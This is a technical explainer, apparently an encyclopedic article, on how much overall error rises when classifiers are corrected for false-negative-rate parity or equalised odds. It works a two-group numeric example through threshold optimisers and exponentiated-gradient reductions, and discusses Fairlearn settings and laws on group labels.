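# The cost in overall error of equalising error rates between groups with threshold optimisers and exponentiated-gradient reductions

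## Error rates, demographic groups and what parity asks

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. Its error rates often differ between groups. For example, a screening model may miss one in ten sick men but one in four sick women. A large research literature on such gaps has developed since about 2016, and two methods for narrowing them have become standard. A threshold optimiser leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off, while an exponentiated-gradient reduction retrains the model under a fairness constraint. Either method can raise the classifier's overall error rate. The size of the increase depends on the data, the sensitive attribute (the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race, sex or age) and the exact condition that the designer imposes.

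### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first give each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance that the case is positive. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every case that scores above 0.5 as positive and the rest as negative. A score is calibrated when it equals the actual frequency of positives among the cases that receive it, so 60% of the people with a calibrated score of 0.6 turn out to be positive.

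Set against the truth, a decision can come out in four ways. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it labels negative, in other words a miss. A true negative is a negative case with a negative label, and a false positive is a negative case with a positive label, a false alarm. Three rates follow from the counts:

false-negative rate (FNR) = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives)

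false-positive rate (FPR) = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

overall error rate = (false negatives + false positives) / all cases

The true-positive rate is one minus the FNR. The FNR concerns only people who are truly positive and the FPR only people who are truly negative, while the overall error rate mixes the two in proportions that the base rate sets. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Misses make up base rate × FNR of all cases, false alarms make up (1 − base rate) × FPR, and so

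overall error rate = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

A classifier can therefore have a low overall error and a very high FNR. If 5% of people are positive, a model that labels everyone negative is wrong 5% of the time but misses every positive case, so its FNR is 100%.

The overall error rate also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With a calibrated score, that makes 0.5 the best threshold, because a positive label for someone who scores 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time and a negative label is wrong 60% of the time. If the two errors carry different penalties and correct decisions carry none, the best threshold is the penalty for a false positive divided by the sum of the two penalties. This is a special case of a formula that Corbett-Davies and Goel derive in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the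 paper on which the threshold optimiser is based, Hardt, Price and Srebro consider a lender for whom a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18 times as much as a refusal to someone who would have repaid. That lender's best threshold is an 82% chance of repayment.

### Two groups under one threshold

This example uses two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and a score with four possible values. The score is calibrated in each group, so 90% of the people who score 0.9 are truly positive, and likewise for the other values.

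| Score | Label at threshold 0.5 | People in A | Of whom truly positive | People in B | Of whom truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.6 | positive | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.4 | negative | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.1 | negative | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 580 | 1,000 | 370 |

One threshold of 0.5 for everybody gives these results:

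| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 480 | 210 | 690 |
| False negatives | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| False positives | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| True negatives | 300 | 540 | 840 |
| Base rate | 58% | 37% | 47.5% |
| FNR | 17.2% | 43.2% | 27.4% |
| FPR | 28.6% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 25% | 23.5% |

The classifier misses about one true case in six in group A and more than two in five in group B. Both groups face the same rule, and a score of 0.4 means the same thing in each, but the positives in B tend to have lower scores. In A, 360 of the 580 positives have a score of 0.9, and only 100 fall below the threshold. In B, only 90 of the 370 positives have a score of 0.9, while 160 have scores of 0.4 or 0.1 and so get a negative label. That label is more likely to be right than wrong for any one person at 0.4, but 120 of the 300 people in B with that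 score are positive.

B's negatives also cluster at the low scores, so its FPR is half of A's. The same pattern appeared in the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false-negative rate for white ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) confirmed these differences but found that the scores were approximately calibrated.

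Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold rule applies one standard to people whose scores lie near the cut-off, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of it, so it depends on the group's whole distribution of risk. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later rearrested for violent offences, so the two groups' risk distributions must differ whatever features the model uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates reflects those distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

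The gap still deserves attention, because differing base rates are only one source of it. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%, but half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of the other scores 0.6 and half 0.4. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the FNR is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. Better data about the second group might reduce that gap. Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves show with a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated while it rejects reliable borrowers who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Hardt and colleagues take the more modest view that a gap can help identify concerns that need closer scrutiny but proves nothing by itself. The counts in the table fit that view, since they show that B's true cases are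 missed more often but not whether anyone could have detected them.

### What the parity criteria require

FNR parity requires the classifier to miss the same share of true cases in every group. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's label and G for the group. FNR parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) is the same for every group g.

Equal true-positive rates and equal false-negative rates are the same condition, which Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity. Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal false-positive rates, so the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the group G given the true label Y. Demographic parity requires only that the same share of each group receive a positive label, regardless of the true label, so even a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ.

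In the running example, the FNR gap is 26 percentage points and the FPR gap is about 14, in opposite directions, so the single threshold fails both FNR parity and equalised odds. Both criteria are forms of error-rate parity, but that phrase has a second meaning. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, part of the manual for an open-source library that implements both correction methods, uses "error rate parity" to mean equal overall error rates. On that measure A and B are only three points apart, at 22% and 25%, and someone who checked nothing else would conclude that the classifier serves the two groups about equally well.

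Parity constrains only the difference in error rates between groups, so the rates can be high as long as they are equal. A rule that labels everyone positive satisfies equalised odds, since both groups have an FNR of zero and an FPR of 100%, but in the example it would be wrong about 52.5% of people. Labelling everyone negative also satisfies equalised odds, with an error of 47.5%. The practical task is therefore always to find the classifier with the lowest error among those that meet the parity condition. The increase in overall error due to parity is that classifier's error minus the 23.5% error of the uncorrected rule.

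The usual picture of the available choices is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), which plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold varies. A very high threshold labels nobody positive and sits at the bottom left corner. A very low one labels everybody positive and sits at the top right. Each group has its own curve:

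| Threshold | A: FPR | A: true-positive rate | B: FPR | B: true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9.5% | 62.1% | 1.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 82.8% | 14.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.25 | 57.1% | 96.6% | 42.9% | 89.2% |

Thresholds further down the table catch more true cases and raise more false alarms in both groups. At each of these thresholds, B lies lower and further left on such a chart than A. FNR parity means that the groups are at the same height, and equalised odds means that they are at the same point. Equalised odds is much harder to meet because the two curves may not meet at a useful point, whereas a designer can usually find a point of the same height on each.

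### Which mistake counts as a miss

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends FNR parity when people agree on the ground truth and false negatives cause most of the harm, as with serious illness. A sick patient whom the model labels healthy gets no follow-up, while a healthy patient whom it flags gets a further test. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, bases the choice of metric on the purpose of the intervention. Auditors should compare how often each group is wrongly passed over if a positive label brings help, and compare false positives if it brings punishment, such as detention before trial. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* adds that if historical bias has affected the labels, equal error rates measured against them may mean little. For instance, if a model predicts arrests, its FNR is measured against arrests rather than crimes.

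What counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on which class is coded as positive, and that choice is a convention. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues, 2025) codes a hospital stay of four days or more as positive, so a false negative is a patient who needs to stay but whom the model expects to leave early. Hardt and colleagues code loan repayment as positive, so their false negative is a reliable borrower whom the lender refuses. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the exponentiated-gradient reduction for this purpose, also uses a loan example but codes default as positive. The refused reliable borrower is then a false positive, and a false negative is a defaulter whom the lender accepts.

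Anyone comparing studies can confuse false-positive and false-negative rates, because studies differ in which outcome they call positive. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat denying a loan as the positive action, so they describe equal opportunity as equality of false-positive rates, although Hardt and colleagues define it by true-positive rates. In chest X-ray research, the convention can change within a single paper. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure missed illness by the false-negative rate when the label is a disease, but by the false-positive rate when the label is "no finding", because a sick patient labelled "no finding" is a false positive. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* does the same. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines systems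 that warn universities about struggling students, uses "predicted successful" as the positive class, so a struggling student whom the system misses is a false positive, and a student who is doing fine but is flagged and takes up an adviser's time is a false negative.

Swapping the positive and negative labels in the running example leaves the overall error at 23.5%, because the same predictions are wrong. But the old FPR becomes the new FNR, and group A now has the higher FNR, 28.6% against 14.3% for group B. A designer who wants FNR parity would therefore try to help group B under the original coding and group A under the reversed one, even though the people and scores are the same. Equalised odds does not have this problem, because it constrains both rates.

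### Where the two methods act

Abakasanga and colleagues, who applied both methods to hospital records from Wales, group interventions by whether they take place before, during or after training. The exponentiated-gradient reduction works during training, repeatedly running an ordinary learning algorithm on reweighted data to produce a new model. The threshold optimiser works after training and changes only how an existing model's scores are turned into decisions.

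The two methods need different information because they act at different times. According to Fairlearn, the threshold optimiser must have each person's group at the moment of decision to select the cut-off. The reduction uses group labels in training but, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, does not need them afterwards. The threshold optimiser needs less in another respect, because it can be fitted without the model's inputs or training code. It requires only a sample of people with their scores, groups and true labels, which is the information in the table for groups A and B.

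## How a threshold optimiser equalises false-negative rates

From that sample, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues computes which pairs of false-positive and true-positive rates each group can reach. It then finds the pair with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the parity condition. The resulting rule assigns a label using only a person's score and group, so they call it a derived predictor.

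### The rates a group can reach

In the running example the score has only four values, so group B's ROC curve has five points: the bottom left and top right corners, and one for each of the thresholds 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. B's true-positive rate jumps from 56.8% at a threshold of 0.5 to 89.2% at 0.25, because the lower threshold adds all 300 people who score 0.4 to the predicted positives.

A threshold optimiser can reach rates between those of two thresholds by choosing between the thresholds at random. Suppose the classifier tosses a fair coin for each person in B, and applies the threshold 0.5 on heads and 0.25 on tails. On average, half of the people at 0.4 then get a positive label, and B's rates are midway between those of the two thresholds, with a true-positive rate of 73% and a false-positive rate of 28.6%. Weighting the coin gives any other point on the straight line between the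 two pairs of rates. The resulting classifier is random only for people who score between the thresholds, since anyone above both always gets a positive label and anyone below both always gets a negative one.

Joining the points of the curve in this way gives its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the whole curve. The hull's lower edge is the diagonal of the chart, which a classifier reaches by ignoring the score and labelling people at random. Its upper edge is the highest true-positive rate the group can have at each FPR. Where the ROC curve dips below this edge, mixing the thresholds on either side of the dip catches more true cases than a single threshold with the same FPR. Hardt and colleagues point out that a mix of two thresholds is enough to reach any point in the hull.

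### The loss and the search

The designer sets a penalty for each kind of mistake: ℓ(1,0) for a false positive and ℓ(0,1) for a false negative. Hardt and colleagues print the loss as a penalty-weighted sum of the two rates, without the share of positives and negatives in the population. With equal penalties, that sum tracks the overall error rate only if half of all cases are positive. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, put the shares in:

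loss = ℓ(1,0) × p₀ × FPR + ℓ(0,1) × p₁ × FNR

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of all cases that are truly negative and truly positive, and the two rates are calculated over all groups combined. If both penalties are 1, the loss is the overall error rate.

FNR parity requires every group to have the same true-positive rate. For any given rate, the best option for each group is the point on the upper edge of its hull at that rate, where the FPR is lowest. The designer therefore has to choose only one number, the common true-positive rate.

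The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of the common true-positive rate, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum. The loss is convex because catching more true cases means giving positive labels to people with lower scores, and each additional true positive brings more false positives than the one before. Ternary search computes the loss at two points that divide the range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the point with the higher loss, and repeats on what is left. In the running example, the first two candidates are common true-positive rates of 33.3% and 66.7%, with overall errors of 34.4% and 26%, so the search drops everything below 33.3%. The next two are 55.6% and 77.8%, with errors of 27.3% and 25.9%, so it drops everything below 55.6%. After 18 rounds the remaining interval is narrower than a tenth of a percentage point.

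If scores are continuous, so that almost no two people share one, the ROC curve has no jumps and every false-negative rate can be achieved with some threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that the best way to equalise false-negative rates is then to use one fixed threshold per group, without randomisation.

### The corrected example

These are the lowest numbers of errors for groups A and B at several true-positive rates that the two groups share. The error counts are averages over the coin tosses, rounded to whole numbers.

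| True-positive rate in both groups | Errors in A | Errors in B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.8% (B's original rate) | 287 | 250 | 26.9% |
| 62.1% | 260 | 260 | 26.0% |
| 82.8% (A's original rate) | 220 | 298 | 25.9% |
| 89.2% | 239 | 310 | 27.4% |
| 96.6% | 260 | 528 | 39.4% |

The minimum is at a true-positive rate of 82.8%. Group A keeps its threshold of 0.5, and group B's rate has to rise to match A's. B has 370 true cases, so it needs about 306 true positives, 96 more than the 210 it has. The next-highest score in B is 0.4, shared by 300 people. Labelling all of them positive would add 120 true positives, so the classifier labels each one positive with a probability of about 80%. This is the same as applying a threshold of 0.25 to a random 80% of group B and 0.5 to the other 20%.

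| | B before | B after | Both groups before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 160 | 64 | 260 | 164 |
| False positives | 90 | 234 | 210 | 354 |
| FNR | 43.2% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| FPR | 14.3% | 37.2% | 20% | 33.7% |
| Error rate | 25% | 29.8% | 23.5% | 25.9% |

About 240 more people in B now get a positive label. Their score of 0.4 is calibrated, so 40% of them are truly positive, giving 96 fewer missed cases and 144 more false alarms. The net 48 extra errors among 2,000 people account for the whole 2.4 percentage point increase in the error rate. The correction also moves B's false-positive rate from 14 points below A's to almost 9 points above it.

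Whether the extra errors are worth it depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Most people would probably accept three false alarms for every two cases found if the positive label leads to a harmless follow-up test, but they might not if it leads to surgery.

The table of common rates also shows that two solutions with nearly the same overall error can affect the groups very differently. At a true-positive rate of 62.1%, the overall error is 26%, only about two errors more than at the minimum. The classifier reaches that rate mainly by making group A worse off. It gives a negative label to everyone in A who scores 0.6, so A's misses rise from 100 to 220, and both groups end up with an FNR of 37.9%. The two solutions are almost tied because closing the gap by one percentage point adds 1.85 errors if B's rate rises and 1.93 if A's rate falls. If B had 1,050 people instead of 1,000, with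 the same mix of scores, the optimiser would choose the solution that lowers A's rate, which has more than twice as many missed cases. A designer who cares mostly about misses should therefore set a higher penalty for them before imposing parity, because with equal penalties a small difference in group size can determine which solution the optimiser chooses.

The optimiser needs the coin because the score is so coarse. No pair of fixed thresholds gives A and B the same true-positive rate, except trivial pairs that label everybody positive or everybody negative. The closest useful pair, 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, leaves a gap of 5.3 points. A finer score would remove the need for chance and probably some of the added error. If the model could rank the 300 people at 0.4, the optimiser would give positive labels to the most likely cases among them rather than to a random 80%, and would find the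 missing 96 with fewer false alarms.

### Equalised odds needs a common point

The groups' ROC curves may not meet at a useful point, so for equalised odds Hardt and colleagues search the region inside every group's hull. Its upper edge follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each FPR, so the corrected classifier's performance depends on the group for which the model works worst. Ternary search again finds the point on that edge with the lowest expected loss.

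In the running example, the best common point has an FPR of 42.9% and a true-positive rate of 89.2%. Group B reaches it with a fixed threshold of 0.25. At the same FPR, A's curve is slightly higher, at 89.7%, so the classifier has to perform a little worse in A than it could. One way to do this is to choose between the thresholds 0.5 and 0.25 with equal probability for each person in A, but ignore the score for a random 1% of them, giving each a positive label with probability 42.9%. About two of the 400 people in A who score 0.9 then get a negative label by chance. The overall error rate is 27.6%, which is 4.1 points higher than under the uncorrected rule, compared with an increase of 2.4 points for FNR parity.

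The optimiser's labels depend far more on chance when the curves are further apart. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, the optimiser equalises odds across six racial categories for a model that predicts hospital readmission in patients with diabetes. The curve for Asian patients is the highest, and the optimiser replaces the score for 44.5% of them with a random label that is positive 51.1% of the time. These figures imply that about 22% of the Asian patients with the highest scores would get a negative label, and about 23% of those with the lowest would get a positive one. The optimiser replaces the score for 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. The guide calls this levelling down, because the better-served group loses accuracy without any benefit to the worse-served group. It also warns that a random chance of a positive label is unacceptable in some settings.

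With FNR parity, the optimiser never has to ignore the score in this way. It may have to choose randomly between two neighbouring thresholds, but every group stays on the upper edge of its own hull.

### Allowing a small gap

Few applications need the rates to match exactly. Cruz and Hardt reformulate the problem so that the designer can choose a slack r, the largest gap that may remain between any two groups. Each group g now has its own pair of rates, and the task is to minimise the loss given above under these conditions:

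(FPR_g, TPR_g) lies in the hull of group g, for every group g

|FPR_g − FPR_h| ≤ r and |TPR_g − TPR_h| ≤ r, for every pair of groups g and h

The overall FPR in the loss is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the actual negatives. The overall FNR is the average of the groups' FNRs, weighted by each group's share of the actual positives. The loss is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rates. With a finite sample, every hull is a polygon, so all the conditions are linear inequalities. The problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for many groups. For FNR parity alone, the designer drops the condition on the FPR. Solving the program for a range of values of r gives the trade-off curve, which shows the lowest overall error reachable at each size of gap.

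For groups A and B the curve looks like this:

| Slack | Overall error, FNR parity | Overall error, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 27.6% |
| 2 points | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 5 points | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 10 points | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Under FNR parity, each point of slack reduces overall error by about 0.09 points, because the classifier can give a few more of B's people at 0.4 a negative label. Slack has a larger effect under equalised odds, where 5 points of it cut the increase in error over the uncorrected rule from 4.1 points to 1.9. Exact equality forces both groups to B's operating point, which is far from A's optimum. With 5 points of slack, A can return to its fixed threshold of 0.5, and B's error rates only have to come near A's, which takes positive labels for about 65% of B's people at 0.4. The remaining FPR gap is 4.2 points, which is within the slack, so the FPR condition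 adds no further error.

Cruz and Hardt give the same explanation in geometric terms. Exact equalised odds restricts all groups to the region where the convex hulls of their ROC curves overlap, which can keep every group but one below its best accuracy. In their example, a slack of 0.05 is enough to return each group to the edge of its own hull, and the optimal solution no longer needs randomisation.

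The size of this effect matters when comparing methods. Many training methods leave a gap of a few points between groups, while the usual threshold optimiser closes it completely. A comparison that ignores the remaining gap therefore makes the threshold optimiser look needlessly inaccurate. Cruz and Hardt identify this as one of two common errors in earlier comparisons, and their comparison of 11,000 models evaluates methods at the same remaining gap.

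### What Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer does

Most people who use the method probably encounter it as ThresholdOptimizer in the Fairlearn library. According to Fairlearn's reference page, it can equalise the false-negative, false-positive, true-negative or true-positive rate, the share of positive labels, or both error rates at once. The default is demographic parity, which means equal shares of positive labels, so a user who wants equal false-negative rates has to select that option.

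The program tries a grid of values for the rate to be equalised, 1,000 by default, instead of using a ternary search. For each value, it finds the best mix of thresholds for every group and adds up the results, weighted by group size. It then keeps the value with the best total. For equalised odds, the grid covers values of the false-positive rate.

The user also picks the objective. The default is accuracy, and maximising it minimises the overall error rate. The main alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. With a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises accuracy is 0.5, but the one that maximises balanced accuracy is the base rate. The user guide gives an example of FNR parity between women and men, using the same readmission data and balanced accuracy as the objective, in which all the thresholds are close to 0.1. Women who score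 above 0.110 get a positive label, and those between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with a probability of 37.1%. For men the thresholds are 0.104 and 0.099, and the probability between them is only 0.2%. Much of the difference in overall error between this classifier and a plain 0.5 rule could come from the change of objective rather than from parity.

A study that ran an early version of ThresholdOptimizer with its default settings may also overstate how much parity raises overall error. Before version 0.10, the optimiser used the model's yes-or-no labels unless the user told it to use the scores. piwheels' *fairlearn*, a page in an archive of Python packages, dates that version to December 2023. Hardt and colleagues provide a construction that starts from labels, but they expect better results from scores, which carry more information. In the running example, an optimiser with only labels can't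 separate B's people at 0.4 from those at 0.1, so raising B's true-positive rate would mean giving positive labels to a random selection of both. The solution with the lowest overall error is then to leave B's labels unchanged and turn a random 31% of A's positive labels into negative ones. This raises the overall error to 29.2%, compared with 25.9% when the optimiser has the scores.

Version 0.13, from October 2025, added a tolerance setting that caps the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, though the user guide still describes the program as satisfying the criterion exactly. The setting is off by default and doesn't work for equalised odds, the condition for which slack reduced error the most in the running example. Cruz and Hardt's own package, error-parity, does accept a tolerance for equalised odds, according to its manual page, socialfoundations' *Constraints*.

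### What the method requires, and the law on group labels

A threshold optimiser needs a score that ranks people reasonably well within each group. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is close to the best possible one, the corrected classifier is close to the best that parity allows, but no choice of threshold can add information that the score lacks. The method also needs enough cases with known outcomes to estimate each group's ROC curve, and these can be hard to get. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of equality assumes that the true rates are known, and a small group's sample may give poor estimates of them.

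The third requirement, the group label at the moment of decision, is the one that raises legal problems. Without a label showing whether a person with a score of 0.4 belongs to A or B, the classifier can't apply the correction. Fairlearn's user guide warns that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment under American law or as direct discrimination under European law.

United States law prohibits separate cut-offs for different groups most clearly in hiring and promotion. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This closely describes a threshold optimiser, although a court would have to decide whether a particular model's score counts as such a test. In credit, a recent change in the law reduces the pressure to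 correct gaps between groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule of April 2026, amends the provisions on disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. As Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains, the rule removed all references to that doctrine from 21 July 2026, and it remains unclear whether the courts will agree. The rule does not permit lenders to set separate cut-offs by race or sex.

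The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This rule suits a one-off audit or a single round of training much better than a threshold optimiser, which needs the group label again for every new person. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories of data, so the restriction doesn't apply to them. Even when a decision-maker may hold a group label, the ban on direct discrimination separately governs whether they may use it to treat two people with the same score differently.

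## How the exponentiated-gradient reduction trains under a parity constraint

The exponentiated-gradient reduction turns one problem with a parity constraint into a series of weighted classification problems that existing software can solve, which is why Agarwal and colleagues call it a reduction. It reruns an ordinary learning algorithm on reweighted data and combines the resulting models. The learning algorithm doesn't have to account for groups or fairness. The method needs group labels only during training, so it can avoid the legal problem of using them when making decisions.

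### Parity as a list of inequalities

FNR parity means that every group's true-positive rate (TPR) equals the rate for all positives taken together. Agarwal and colleagues write each such equality as a pair of inequalities and allow a slack c:

TPR_g − TPR ≤ c and TPR − TPR_g ≤ c, for every group g

Two inequalities apply to each group's true-positive rate, one limiting how far it may be above the overall rate and the other how far it may be below. Two groups give four inequalities, and equalised odds doubles the number by adding the same limits for the false-positive rate. In the running example, the uncorrected classifier catches 72.6% of all true cases. Group A is 10.1 percentage points above that rate and group B is 15.9 points below it.

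The method then looks for the best random mix of classifiers instead of the best single one. If a mix uses one model for 80% of cases and another for 20%, its error rate and true-positive rate are the 80/20 weighted averages of the two models' rates. The error and the constraints are therefore linear in the mixing probabilities, which makes the problem much easier than a search over single classifiers.

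Many other criteria fit this form, including demographic parity and equal overall error rates. Calibration does not, because it concerns the share of actual positives among people who receive a given prediction, and the method requires the groups of people in its conditions to be defined without using the prediction.

### A game over the price of a violation

A standard way to handle constraints is to add them to the objective, each with a multiplier that sets how heavily a violation counts. The result is called a Lagrangian:

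L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ_k λ_k × (violation_k(Q) − c)

Q is the mix of classifiers, k indexes the inequalities, and violation_k is the left-hand side of inequality k. Each multiplier λ_k is zero or more and sets how much violation_k counts relative to overall error. If λ_k is 0.1, one percentage point of violation counts as much as 0.1 percentage points of overall error.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the search as a game between two players. A learner chooses Q to make L as small as possible, and an opponent chooses the multipliers to make it as large as possible. If Q violates a constraint, the opponent can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. If the opponent could raise multipliers without limit, the learner's only good option would be the lowest-error mix that meets every constraint, which is the classifier the designer wants. In practice the method caps the sum of the multipliers.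 (The paper writes this cap as B, which has nothing to do with group B.)

The opponent's best reply to a fixed mix is to set every multiplier to zero if all the constraints hold, and otherwise to put the whole cap on the most violated one. If the multipliers jumped between zero and the cap, the learner would swing from one extreme model to another, so the opponent adjusts them gradually while the learner gives its best reply in every round.

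### From multipliers to example weights

For fixed multipliers, the learner's best reply is a single classifier, and finding it is a weighted classification problem. With FNR parity, the costs of the two labels for a truly positive person in group g are:

cost of a negative label = 1

cost of a positive label = λ_g / π_g − (λ_A + λ_B) / p₁

Here π_g is the share of all training cases that are positives in group g, and p₁ is the share that are positives in both groups combined. λ_g is the multiplier on the group's excess minus the multiplier on its shortfall, so it is negative for a group that the method is helping. The person's weight in training is the cost of a negative label minus the cost of a positive one. Actual negatives keep a weight of 1, unless the designer chose equalised odds, which adjusts their costs in the same way.

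Suppose the multiplier on B's shortfall is 0.1 and the others are zero, so that λ_B = −0.1. In the running example, π_B is 370/2,000 = 0.185 and p₁ is 950/2,000 = 0.475. The weights are then:

positives in B: 1 + 0.1/0.185 − 0.1/0.475 = 1.33

positives in A: 1 − 0.1/0.475 = 0.79

Positives in B gain weight because each one the model catches raises B's rate by 1/370 and the average by only 1/950, which narrows the shortfall. Positives in A lose weight because catching one raises only the average, which widens B's shortfall. The total weight of all positives stays at 950.

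With a weight of w on positives, the best threshold on a calibrated score is 1/(1 + w). If the model sees the group label, it can apply a different threshold in each group:

| Multiplier on B's shortfall | Weight of positives in B | Threshold in B | Weight of positives in A | Threshold in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.152 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.595 |
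| 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A multiplier of 0.1 changes nobody's label, because no one in B has a score between 0.43 and 0.5 and no one in A has a score between 0.5 and 0.56. At about 0.152, B's threshold reaches 0.4, and either label is equally good for the 300 people in B with that score. In this example, that multiplier is also the number of points added to the overall error for each point by which B's shortfall shrinks. At 0.158, A's threshold passes 0.6 and the model starts to reject people in A. The two multipliers are close because raising B's rate and lowering A's rate add almost the same number of errors.

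### How the multipliers move and when the rounds stop

The opponent keeps a running tally θ_k for each inequality. After every round it updates the tally and recomputes the multipliers, where η is a learning rate that sets the size of the steps:

θ_k ← θ_k + η × (violation_k − c)

λ_k = cap × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j))

The method takes its name from these exponentials. A constraint that the classifiers keep violating builds up a large tally, and its multiplier takes a growing share of the cap. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of the cap unused, so all the multipliers can fall towards zero if every constraint holds by a margin. All the multipliers start equal because every tally is zero. Each group's multipliers for excess and shortfall then cancel, so the first model is the uncorrected classifier.

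After each round, the algorithm averages the classifiers trained so far into a mix and averages the multipliers. It then checks how much each player could gain by switching from its average to its best response, and stops when neither could gain more than a tolerance ν. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final mix's training error is then at most 2ν above that of the best mix that meets the constraints, and that its violations on the training data exceed the slack by at most (1 + 2ν)/cap.

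The steps can be large. Fairlearn's implementation, *exponentiated_gradient.py*, sets the cap to 100 by default and the initial learning rate to 2 divided by the cap. With those values, one round on the running example gives positives in B a weight of 1.59 and positives in A a weight of 0.62. The second model therefore accepts people in B at 0.4 and refuses people in A at 0.6. Its true-positive rate is 89.2% in B and 62.1% in A, so a 26-point gap in A's favour has become a 27-point gap in B's favour.

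To speed up training, Fairlearn also solves a linear program from the second round on to find the best mix of the classifiers found so far. It keeps that mix if it is closer to equilibrium than the plain average. In the example, a mix of 51% of the first model and 49% of the second already satisfies FNR parity. Its overall error is 25.9%, within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible.

But this mix misses 27.4% of true cases in both groups (260 people), compared with 17.2% (164 people) under the threshold optimiser's solution. The stopping rule may not distinguish the two solutions, because it uses only the error and the constraint violations. Fairlearn bases its default tolerance on the statistical uncertainty in the measured error, and with 2,000 cases the standard error is about one percentage point. A designer who cares mostly about misses should therefore check the final mix's false-negative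 rate.

### Why the output is a random mix

In the example, no single multiplier makes the learner return a classifier with equal rates. Just below 0.152, the learner returns the uncorrected model, which leaves B 26 points behind. Just above 0.152, it returns a model that accepts all 300 people in B at 0.4, which puts B 6.4 points ahead. If the steps are small enough, the multiplier stays near 0.152 and the learner switches between the two models. The second model's violation is about a quarter the size of the first's, so the second model has to appear about four times as often for the violations to balance.

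The average over all rounds is then a mix of about 80% of the generous model and 20% of the uncorrected one, which matches the threshold optimiser's solution. The two methods agree because the score and the group are the model's only features. With more features, retraining can also change how the model ranks people within a group, which changing thresholds cannot do. For example, if a feature predicts well in B but not in A, extra weight on B's positives may lead the learner to rely on it more.

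According to Fairlearn's reference page, the deployed program picks one of the trained models at random for each case and applies it, rather than tossing a coin between two thresholds. If the models disagree about a person, that person's label depends on chance and can change if the operator runs the program again. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the person's outcome still depends on an arbitrary draw.

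### Grid search for a single model

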